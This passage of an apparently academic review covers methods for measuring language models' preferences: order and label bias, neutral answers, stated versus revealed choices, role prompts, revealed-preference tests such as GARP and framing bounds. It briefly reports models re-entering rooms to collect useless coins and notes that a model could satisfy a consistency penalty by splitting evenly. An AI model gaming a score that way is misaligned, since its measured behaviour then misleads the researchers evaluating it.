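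The prompt should also give the model the same role throughout, or no role at all, since a new role can bring different preferences.

### Order and labels

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between X and Y, ten times with X as option A and ten times with Y as option A. The table shows four models she might encounter.

| Model | Chooses X when X comes first | Chooses X when Y comes first | Average |
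|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Picks at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Leans toward X and toward "A" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Leans toward X only | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |

A report should show the results for both orders in separate columns, because the average alone doesn't distinguish the first model from the second, or the third from the fourth.

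Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders and argue that a model answers "A" in both when it is indifferent but has to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. Its answers clearly depended on the options, and it valued the car at somewhere near $3,000. Mazeika and colleagues also found that fitted utilities predicted new choices better after averaging. This is weaker evidence for their interpretation, because averaging would help with any consistent bias toward one position, whether or not the bias reflects indifference.

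How close to indifferent such a model is depends on the size of the habit. Wang and colleagues estimated it from their models' choices of tasks with this formula:

$$\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \frac{u_{\text{first}} - u_{\text{second}} + \alpha}{400}$$

Here $u$ is the utility of each task and $\alpha$ is the model's bias toward the first option, both in Elo points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between occupational tasks, $\alpha$ was 964, so it would favor the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of 257 to 1.

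Suppose a model with this bias values one task 600 points above another, enough to choose it 97% of the time if position had no effect. It would choose the better task 99.99% of the time when it came first and 11% of the time when it came second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference. On the log-odds scale, the two probabilities correspond to 1,564 and −364 points, which average to the full 600. Ten answers per order are too few to measure odds that extreme, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from hundreds of pairs at once, which assumes that the bias is the same for every pair.

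A safeguard that takes less work is to vary the stakes, as in the example of the car. If a modest change to one option makes the model pick the same option in both orders, the original options were close in value. If only an enormous change does so, the model had a preference that its "always A" answers didn't show.

A bias measured on one set of questions may not hold for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second option by 284 points when choosing between questions to answer, but the first by 196 points when choosing between occupational tasks. Models that reasoned had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points on both sets regardless of direction, compared with 230 and 417 points for models that did not.

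Reversing the options leaves another ambiguity, because "A" is still at the top. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of models that judge photographs of people, varied the order and the letters independently. Applied to the patient example, this gives four layouts:

| Layout, from top to bottom | Always answers "a" | Always picks the top line |
|---|---|---|
| (a) treat, (b) do not treat | Treat | Treat |
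| (b) do not treat, (a) treat | Treat | Do not treat |
| (a) do not treat, (b) treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| (b) treat, (a) do not treat | Do not treat | Treat |

A habit of choosing "A" and a habit of choosing the first option produce identical answers in an ordinary swap, which exchanges the options but keeps "A" at the top. It isn't settled which habit is more common. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites experiments which found that the letters contributed more to the bias than the positions did, and a finding that 43 models favored "A" even with the options in random order. Randomizing the options cannot separate the two habits if "A" stays at the top.

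Testing every order is impractical for longer lists, since ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of choices between cultural values, used a Latin square design, in which each option appears about equally often in each position. Across 17 models, the remaining association between position and choice was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

Order effects are often small in newer models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models chose an option 2.1 percentage points more often on average when it was moved to the top. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer to a question in all 33 trials, 12 of which reversed the options. GPT-5-mini was an exception, favoring the first option by 15.8 points when restating its view freely but the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice.

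Balancing the order makes results more consistent, but not necessarily correct. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, cites evidence that averaging each order with its reverse reduces disagreement partly because the results converge on the same wrong answer. The same could happen with preferences, and it would go unnoticed because there is no answer key to check them against.

### "Equal" and "it depends"

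A forced choice produces a winner even when the model has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the forced choice mattered by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. Its answers on a four-point scale with no midpoint produced a hierarchy of countries. When a five-point scale included "no preference", the model chose that option for every pair.

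Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy comes largely from the question format. But they asked about each pair in both directions and averaged the results, so a simple preference for one end of the scale would have canceled out. Something about the countries must have affected the forced answers. GPT-4o may have had a slight tendency that it treated as negligible when a neutral answer was allowed, or its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. The forced answers are still relevant to an agent that must send supplies to one of two countries and cannot choose "no preference".

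Other features of the format also affected the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 a set of international opinion questions, and reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Requiring the models to give reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

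The most direct test of abstention is *Mind the Gap*, published by Pranav Mahajan and colleagues in January 2026. It compares how 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For the stated ranking, each model repeatedly picked which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in scenarios such as monitoring a clinical trial, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The study then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

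When the questions about values and the dilemmas were both forced choices, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The study then allowed "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the questions about values and left those answers out of the ranking. Between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and the correlation also rose for most other models. When the study allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

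The first exclusion probably removed noise. If a model has no preference between two values, forcing a choice produces an arbitrary winner, and enough of these make a ranking unreliable. But the exclusion also changes what the ranking measures, because a value's score becomes its share of wins among decisive answers only. Suppose a model gives decisive answers in only 2 of 15 comparisons involving privacy, and privacy wins both, while it gives decisive answers in all 15 involving truthfulness, and truthfulness wins 12. Privacy then ranks higher, with 100% against 80%, although the model did not choose it over 13 of the other values.

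The collapse in the third condition is also evidence that leaving out neutral answers does more than reduce noise in the rankings. If that were its only effect, leaving them out of both parts should have helped further. It probably didn't because too little data remained. A model that stays neutral in 95% of the dilemmas leaves 150 decisive choices from which to rank 16 values, and those dilemmas may be unusual. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the models' principles and choices conflict. Likewise, the figure of 0.7 shows only that Llama's forced choices roughly match its principles where it stated one.

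The forced answers could help to distinguish noise from selection. For each pair that a model called equal, an experimenter can check which value the model chose when it had to pick one. Leaving the pair out removes noise if the winner changes with the order or the phrasing, but it discards a preference if the same value wins in both orders and all five of the study's phrasings. The experimenter can also delete the same number of comparisons at random and see whether the correlation rises as much.

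The position of the neutral options can also affect responses. In *Mind the Gap*, "equal" was always option C and "it depends" was always option D. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option through three positions in a test of social bias. The overall abstention rate changed by less than three percentage points, but responses to 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and an abstention because of position alone.

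The two neutral answers also differ in meaning. "Equal" means a tie, while "it depends" means the question leaves out something relevant, which is a sensible reply to whether privacy should generally outrank care. Combining them loses this distinction. The safest design is to ask each question twice, in separate contexts, once with the neutral options and once without them, and then report how often the model abstained and how it answered those same pairs without the neutral options.

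### What models say and what they do

A model's stated and revealed preferences can differ simply because the questions used to measure them are about different things, rather than because the model is inconsistent. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. They estimated how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases of the general question, and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions but did choose in the scenarios.

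In one example, GPT said that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then steered a car into one pedestrian to save five but refused to steer into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, but someone can accept the first trade and reject the second without contradiction, because two deaths are worse than one. In another example, the general question is whether people prioritize attractiveness over money in a partner, while in the matching scenario the model picks a partner. The first answer is a belief about people, so it need not match the second. The 37-point gap includes differences like these, and an experimenter would need to hold the outcomes fixed to know how much of it is inconsistency. A stated ratio of how bad missed illnesses are relative to false alarms allows a tighter comparison, because it can be checked against the ratio implied by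 a model's treatment decisions.

Wang and colleagues also object that Gu's scenarios are hypothetical and the model faces no consequences. They reserve "revealed preference" for choices that the model has to carry out. (Mazeika and colleagues even call their own forced choices "stated".) Carrying out a choice makes it more than a verbal answer, but doesn't prove that the model cares about the consequence.

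Tagliabue and Dung also let models act on their choices. They first asked three Claude models which topics the models would like to discuss. They then placed each model in a text-based environment of four rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room held letters about the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model toured all four rooms and then chose freely among them, and each condition was run for ten sessions.

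With no costs or rewards, letters on the model's stated interests made up 42% of the letters read by Claude Opus 4, 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is about what random choice would give. Stated preferences therefore matched behavior for two of the three models. When the preferred room cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost 2, the shares were 36% for Opus 4, 28% for Sonnet 4 and 27% for Sonnet 3.7. When the preferred room instead paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in the preferred room, while both Sonnet models read the most letters in the room of criticism.

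Tagliabue and Dung argue that choosing the preferred room a quarter of the time at ten times the price still shows a strong preference. But the coins had no use, so the models lost nothing by spending them, and it is unclear what reason a model would have to earn them. Models also earned coins for entering a room, not for reading, and some went in and out repeatedly to collect them. Their behavior may reflect a habit of maximizing any visible score. The sessions without coins are better evidence about whether the models' actions match their words.

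### Whose preferences a prompt measures

A prompt that assigns a role can greatly change a model's ranking of tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measured the task preferences of a model's default assistant character and several characters assigned by prompts. The utilities of an "evil" character correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so an average of the two would not describe either character's preferences.

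The study looked for preferences that belong to the model itself, beneath all the roles it plays, by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts utilities from the model's internal activity. A probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.243, so the characters share part of the machinery that represents preferences. However, the study found no clear sign that all the characters tend toward a common set of preferences.

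Some role prompts ask for a prediction about somebody else. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. These numbers describe the model's beliefs about politicians. The same problem can be less obvious. In one of Gu's scenarios, GPT chose the more attractive partner when the prompt named it Peter and the richer one when the prompt named it Kate, though each partner's looks and income were the same in both prompts. It may have answered with what it expected a typical man or woman to want. It explained its choice in terms of compatibility and did not mention gender.

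Models do not always fully adopt a role. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, playing an engineer, answered a direct question by describing itself as both a large language model and an engineer. An experimenter therefore can't assume that its choices reflect only the engineer's preferences.

Assigning a model a role can change its apparent preferences even when the role seems irrelevant. Khan and colleagues had models judge the same cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They expected no difference, but apparent preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. They treat this as instability, but an applicant and a hiring manager may reasonably want different things from a letter.

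The patient example shows why consistency tests should stay within one role. Suppose a model's cost ratio is 3 when it acts as an emergency doctor and 2 when it acts as a hospital accountant. At a 30% chance of illness, the doctor always treats and the accountant never does. An experimenter who mixes the two roles equally sees treatment half of the time and may conclude that the model has no stable preference, even though it is consistent within each role. Other consistency tests, such as those based on choices within a budget, should also stay within one role for this reason.

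A test should give the model the role it will have in use. For a general chatbot this is usually the default assistant, and for a hospital's software it is the role set by the hospital's instructions. Testing two roles, such as a doctor and an accountant, requires running the full set of wordings, orders and repetitions for each.

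## Testing whether one set of preferences fits every frame

Before fitting a utility function to a model's answers under several wordings, it makes sense to check whether any utility function could have produced them all, because fitting software will return numbers either way. Economists have an exact test for this that assumes almost nothing about the function's shape. They designed it for purchases, in which an agent divides a budget between goods. A single purchase is informative because the agent passes over every other bundle it could have afforded.

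### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a model buys bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. If $x_s$ would have cost less, the preference is strict. Preferences form chains, so a model that prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_2$ to $x_3$ should prefer $x_1$ to $x_3$. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions by requiring that, if a chain of purchases leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, the model never bought $x_s$ at prices where $x_t$ would have cost less.

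Here are two purchases that break the rule. The model has an income of 10 each time.

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

The model bought (2, 4) in one choice and (4, 2) in another. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. If it always prefers more of both goods, no single ranking of bundles explains both purchases.

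The link from this rule to utility is a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds a method for evaluating language models on it. According to the theorem, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good could have produced them. Both conditions are also equivalent to the existence of numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, one pair for each purchase, such that for every two purchases

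$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

$u_t$ is the utility of the bundle and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money at that purchase. In the example, $p_1 \cdot (x_2 - x_1) = 8 - 10 = -2$, so $u_2$ must be at least $2\lambda_1$ below $u_1$. By the same calculation in the other direction, $u_1$ must be at least $2\lambda_2$ below $u_2$, and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

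Andrews stresses that the result is an "if and only if". A model that passes has met every requirement that utility maximization places on those purchases, so no other test of the same data could show a violation.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one small inconsistency among many purchases is enough to fail it. The usual graded measure is the critical cost efficiency index. It counts $x_t$ as preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the model spent on $x_t$, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. Each bundle in the example cost 80% of the budget when the model bought the other, so the index is 0.8. A trader could exploit the inconsistency by buying (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and selling it to the model for 10 at the second, then buying (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and selling it to the model for 10 at the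 first. The trader would gain 4 for every 20 the model spends.

The index can miss a GARP violation when two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose that at prices (2, 1) the model has an income of 8 and buys (3, 2). The earlier bundle, (2, 4), would also have cost 8, so the purchase reveals a weak preference for (3, 2). But when the model bought (2, 4) for 10, (3, 2) cost only 7. These choices violate GARP, but any $e$ below 1 removes the tie and the contradiction, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such cases have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently at random, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and income. The last condition is another reason to ask each question in a fresh context.

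### Pooling the wordings

Testing each wording separately can miss inconsistencies between wordings, which matter most here. If the model made the first purchase above under one wording and the second under another, there would be only one purchase to test under each wording, and a single purchase can't be inconsistent with itself. Collecting more purchases under each wording may not help, as this extended example shows.

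| | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Bought at prices (2, 1) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | (2, 4) | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Second wording | (8, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 |
| Both wordings together | | | 0.8 |

Whatever the prices, the model spends 80% of its money on the second good under the first wording and 80% on the first good under the second wording. Each spending rule maximizes an ordinary utility function, so the model could face a thousand budgets under each wording and score 1 on both sets, and the conflict would appear only when the two sets are combined.

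Andrews proposes testing models in this combined way, counting any violation between different descriptions of the same formal problem. This is the right standard for equivalent frames, because a utility that depends only on outcomes must fit the choices made under all of them.

But rewording a single budget, even a hundred times, would never reveal a GARP violation. At prices (1, 2), the model in the table bought (2, 4) under one wording and (8, 1) under the other. Both cost 10, so GARP allows the model to be indifferent between them. The violation comes from comparing purchases at different prices. A stricter rule, the strong axiom of revealed preference, does not allow ties between different bundles, so it would detect the reversal from this budget alone, but it would also count every random fluctuation as a violation.

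Random fluctuation is also a problem for GARP when the temperature is above zero. A simple control is to compute the index on two pooled runs of the first wording, then on one run of each wording pooled together. Only the difference between the two values is evidence of a framing effect.

This test, like other consistency tests, should stay within one role, as Andrews also recommends. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found a significant shift in 37% of comparisons when the deployment context changed, and in 10% after a paraphrase.

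For forced choices between two options, the counterpart of a GARP violation is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in choices between investments. Their 12 models scored between 0.857 and 1 on an index where 1 means no cycles, and no model ever preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. Adding a third, clearly worse investment disrupted their choices more. On an index where 1 means the odds between the original two stay the same, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends auditing a model's consistency before asking it for numerical values, and suggests choosing between models partly based on the result.

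### What the tests have found

The best-known result is from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for the decision-maker and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 runs of each task at temperature 0, the average index was between 0.997 and 0.999. For 347 people who did the same tasks or variations of them, the averages in the standard version were between 0.963 and 0.985.

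Chen and colleagues then stated the same prices as the number of points one unit costs, rather than the number of units one point buys. The budgets were identical, but the model's average index fell sharply.

| Task | Units per point | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| Now or in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Self or stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 |

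They computed the index separately for each wording. Pooling the purchases from both wordings can't raise the index, because extra purchases can only add contradictions. One utility function for both wordings would therefore score at most 0.698 on average in the task with the stranger. People also became less consistent under the second wording, but their consistency fell less than the model's.

This drop probably reflects the model's failure to use the prices rather than a change in its preferences, because a model that had only come to prefer one asset would still have responded to prices. Under the first wording, the model bought less of a good as its price rose, with rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. Under the second, the correlation was −0.05 for risky assets and +0.27 for money shared with a stranger.

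In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. Consistency scores averaged at least 0.994 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and between 0.953 and 0.994 for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing free allocation with a list of 21 options lowered the scores of the small models but not of the large ones. The standard version kept earlier rounds in the conversation, which may have made the models look more consistent.

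Studies disagree about the effect of roles. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave o1-mini similar budget tasks and reported an average index of 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialization makes decisions less rational. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested 14 personas, including occupations, on four models and two tasks, and found no significant change in the index in any of the 112 comparisons.

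The second result is more credible. A model would get an index near 0.127 if one good cost eight times as much as the other and it spent everything on the expensive one, whichever that was. It's hard to see why playing a biotechnology expert would cause this, and an error in reading or scoring the answers seems at least as likely. Wen's three agents also have similar numbers of GARP violations (99, 88 and 100), and the biotechnology expert has the fewest. Wen's comparison figure for GPT, 0.873, does not match the averages that Chen and colleagues report for their standard version.

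In economic games, however, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' preferences. A role can thus change what a model chooses while its choices within that role stay consistent.

Moral choices give weaker results. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) asked 39 models how far they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Moral questions have no prices, so Seror created trade-offs by restricting the answers. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one of up to 100 sets of five answers, and the restriction changed each round. To agree more with one statement, the model had to change its other answers in ways it might not prefer.

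Even a consistent model could fail GARP, because a short menu may leave out its preferred answer. Seror therefore compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven models beat at least 95% of the random choosers, and two of these beat 99%. By luck, about two of the 39 models would reach the 95% mark, so some models' answers had real structure. For the other 32, the test could not rule out random choice at that level. Some of them always picked option 1, which amounts to random choice because the options came in random order.

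Even the successful models were far from perfectly consistent, with indices as low as 0.333. Seror's term "approximately stable" therefore means that the models' moral choices were more consistent than chance, which is a much weaker property than a single utility function fitting every choice. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also used only one wording, so it can't show whether the structure would hold if the prompts were paraphrased.

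### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass the test with no utility function that anyone could pin down. Suppose it always spends half its money on each good. With an income of 10, it buys (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2) and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1). For a bundle with $x$ units of the first good and $y$ of the second, both of these utility functions explain the purchases:

$$U_1 = xy \qquad\qquad U_2 = \min(x + 2y,\; 2x + y)$$

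$U_1$ and $U_2$ lead to different predictions for new choices. Offered (3, 3) or (11, 0), a model with $U_1$ takes (3, 3), because $U_1$ is 9 for (3, 3) and 0 for (11, 0). A model with $U_2$ takes (11, 0), because $U_2$ is 11 for (11, 0) and 9 for (3, 3). More budgets would narrow the range of possible functions, but more than one function will fit any finite number of purchases. To predict a model's behavior, researchers have to add assumptions about the function's form and check the predictions on choices not used to fit it.

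The same model also shows that an answering habit can earn a perfect score. Always splitting the points evenly, or always putting them all on good A, satisfies GARP at every set of prices and takes no understanding of the goods. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on even splits when the prices were in an unfamiliar form, but it can't have done so every time, because it would then have scored 1. Andrews suggests that developers train models to avoid violations by adding a penalty, but a model could eliminate the penalty by learning to split everything evenly. Andrews acknowledges that coherent preferences may still be bad ones and treats the penalty as a supplement to other training.

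New frames can expose some of these habits. If a model always favors the good labeled A, swapping the labels changes which good it favors. If a model splits its money evenly between lines, listing the first of two goods twice under different names raises its spending on that good from half to two-thirds. In both cases, the contradiction appears when the experimenter pools the choices from different frames.

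A pass also means little if almost any behavior would pass. With the two budgets in the first example, a model fails only if it spends less than a third of its budget on the first good at prices (1, 2) and less than a third on the second good at prices (2, 1). A model that picked points on the two budget lines at random would do both one time in nine, so it would pass 89% of the time. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed, because 25 budgets give many more chances for a contradiction. Every report of a pass should include the pass rate of random choosers on the same budgets.

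Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of purchases, a test becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods and about 95% when there are three. The share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices keep varying. Choices contradict each other only if spending leans heavily toward particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it thinly.

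Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods, and expects richer tests to be more demanding because models can answer far more questions than people. Crawford and Tian's result shows that the added difficulty would come from the extra questions. Moving from two goods to twenty while keeping 25 budgets may make the test easier, and simulating random choosers would show this.

### Testing belief and utility together

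GARP applies to choices among bundles with known contents. Many decisions also depend on the model's beliefs about how likely outcomes are, and its choices under different wordings might satisfy GARP even if no single belief fits them all. To check whether one belief and one utility function together could have produced all the choices, Andrews recommends a test that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015.

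Suppose a model can buy claims that pay one unit of money if it rains tomorrow, and others that pay one unit if it stays dry.

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Second wording | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The second bundle would have cost 24 at the first prices, more than the model had to spend, so the first purchase doesn't show which bundle it prefers.

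The two purchases still conflict. Under the first wording, the model holds more rain claims than dry-weather claims, even though rain claims cost twice as much. If an extra dollar is worth no more to the model when it already has more money, this makes sense only if the model considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, a chance of at least two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if the model considers the chance of rain to be at most one-third.

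Echenique and Saito's condition covers all conflicts of this kind. It compares larger payoffs with smaller ones, in any combination where each state of the world and each purchase appears equally often on both sides. For every such combination, the product of the corresponding price ratios must be at most 1. In the example it is

$$\frac{p_1(\text{rain})}{p_1(\text{dry})} \times \frac{p_2(\text{dry})}{p_2(\text{rain})} = \frac{2}{1} \times \frac{2}{1} = 4$$

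Andrews adds a graded score, which counts a comparison only if the larger payoff is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction $e$. The score is the largest $e$ at which the conflict disappears. Here it is 0.5, because each larger payoff is double the smaller one. Unlike the cost efficiency index, this score equals 1 only when the choices pass.

A failed test shows that no single pair of belief and utility fits every frame, but it doesn't always show which of the two changed. In the example, if money is equally useful in both kinds of weather, the belief must have changed. But if the second wording made money seem more useful on a dry day, a fixed belief would also explain the purchases. The patient example has the same ambiguity between the odds of illness and the cost ratio.

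The standard may also be too strict. A model that avoids bets with unknown probabilities can fail, although Andrews notes that some people might want a system to have this caution. Some versions of the test allow for it or let the value of money depend on the state, but they are easier to pass. Every version needs payoffs in money or something like it, so none applies directly to a choice between treating a patient and waiting. Andrews found no published results of such a test on a language model as of August 2026.

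### Keeping what every frame agrees on

When no single set of preferences fits the choices pooled across frames, some of those choices may still be informative. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to keep only the comparisons that are the same in every frame. Suppose a model prefers surgery to a drug and surgery to waiting under both of two wordings, but prefers the drug to waiting under only one. Under this rule, surgery ranks first and the other two options are unranked relative to each other. This incomplete ranking is enough for a user choosing between surgery and either alternative.

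The rule's results depend on which frames the experimenter includes. Each new wording can remove comparisons but never add one, so a single badly written prompt can eliminate a preference that appears under fifty good ones. Random variation has a similar effect. If a model chooses surgery 90% of the time under each of ten wordings, and the experimenter records one answer per wording, all ten answers will agree only 35% of the time. Asking repeatedly under each wording and requiring a clear majority is better. The surviving comparisons also need a check for cycles, because a model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A under every wording.

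Goldin and Reck object that the rule provides no information about the choices that the frame affects, which are often the ones of interest. They also point out that researchers usually see each person choose in only one frame and so can't tell who chooses consistently across frames. Their method estimates the preferences of the consistent group without identifying its members.

### Estimating preferences from two conflicting frames

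Suppose one group of people chooses between X and Y in a frame that favors X, and another group chooses in a frame that favors Y. In the first group, 70% choose X, compared with 40% in the second. Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to interpret these numbers.

| Assumption | What it requires | When one model answers many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The frame does not affect which option a person prefers. | Still necessary. It fails if the wording changes the role or the outcomes. |
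| Frame exogeneity | The groups do not differ in how they would choose, as when assignment is random. | Automatic if every question appears in both frames. |
| Consistency principle | Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers it. | Still necessary. It fails if the model has a habit that operates in both frames. |
| Frame monotonicity | The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. | Unnecessary if every question appears in both frames. |

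Under these assumptions, anyone who chooses X in the frame that favors Y would also have chosen it in the other frame. So 40% of people consistently choose X. Likewise, the 30% who choose Y in the frame that favors X consistently choose Y. Together they make up 70% of the population, and the share of them who prefer X is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + (1 - 0.70)} = \frac{40}{70} \approx 57\%$$

The remaining 30% follow the frame, so their choices do not reveal what they prefer. If none of them prefer X, 40% of the whole population does, and if all of them do, 70% does. Narrowing this range requires a further assumption about how the people who follow the frame differ from those who don't.

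Suppose some people react against the framing and choose X only when the frame favors Y. The table shows two populations of 100 people that produce the same 70% and 40%.

| | Nobody reacts against the frame | Ten people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X in both frames | 40 | 30 |
| Choose Y in both frames | 30 | 20 |
| Follow the frame | 30 | 40 |
| React against the frame | 0 | 10 |
| Consistent choosers who prefer X | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
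| Possible share of everyone who prefers X | 40–70% | 30–80% |

An analyst who wrongly assumed monotonicity would overstate the size of the second population's consistent group and put its preferences too close to an even split. Up to 30 people could react against the frame without changing the two observed percentages. If the analyst makes no assumption about how many do, anywhere from 10% to 100% of the whole population could prefer X, but at least 57% of consistent choosers must prefer it.

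Goldin and Reck also show that most people may prefer X even when most choose Y in both frames. If 45% choose X in one frame and 40% in the other, as many as 85% could prefer X. This would require all of that 85% to switch their choice between frames, but the two percentages can't rule it out.

Testing a language model removes much of this uncertainty. The "population" can be a set of questions, such as whether to treat or wait for each of 100 patients. The experimenter can put each question to the same model in both frames and count the four groups in the table directly. If each frame is presented in a fresh context, the order of the frames does not matter, although Goldin and Reck mention that it may with people.

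Each question still needs several answers per frame. If a model is evenly split on a question in both frames and answers each version only once, its two answers will look consistent half of the time, shifted toward the frame a quarter of the time, and shifted away from it a quarter of the time.

Counting the questions whose answers move against the frame also shows whether it would have been safe to assume monotonicity. In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, at least 92% of changes went toward caution under the loss wording, so the assumption was close to true. Payne's championship and career stories are not equivalent frames, but they show that mixing topics can combine opposite effects, in which case an overall percentage would hide part of the effect.

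The share of questions on which a model prefers X is also less informative than the share of people who prefer X, because it depends on which questions the experimenter wrote. Adding 50 patients who are obviously ill would raise the share for treatment without any change in the model. It is more useful to know which patients the model treats under both wordings, under only one, and under neither.

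The model is probably close to indifferent about the patients in the last group, so we can't assume that its preferences about them resemble its preferences about the rest. Averaging the two answers does not solve this. Averaging works for option order because each option comes first once, but gain and loss wordings have no such symmetry. One wording may shift the model's choice much more than the other, so the midpoint need not be what the model would choose without any framing effect.

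Goldin and Reck suggest that we could also learn about the inconsistent group by making people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they want. Giving them more time might do this. For a language model, the equivalent could be a prompt that states both the chance of success and the chance of failure. If the model's choice of treatment for a patient depends on the wording in the original prompts but not in the fuller ones, the stable choice is evidence of which treatment it prefers for that patient.

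Reasoning before answering is less suitable. It often makes models more consistent, but Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models also tend to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. If a model avoids risk when it answers at once but becomes indifferent to risk when it reasons, its new answers show what it prefers while reasoning, and we can't use them to determine what it preferred when it answered at once.

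## Fitting a utility scale and checking it on new choices

A consistency test does not single out one utility function, so a researcher who wants to predict new choices has to assign a number to each outcome. Researchers usually assume a formula that relates these numbers to choices, find the numbers that best fit the observed choices, and test them on choices left out of the fit. How strong the evidence from a successful test is depends on how much the new choices differ from those used in the fit.

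### From pairwise choices to numbers

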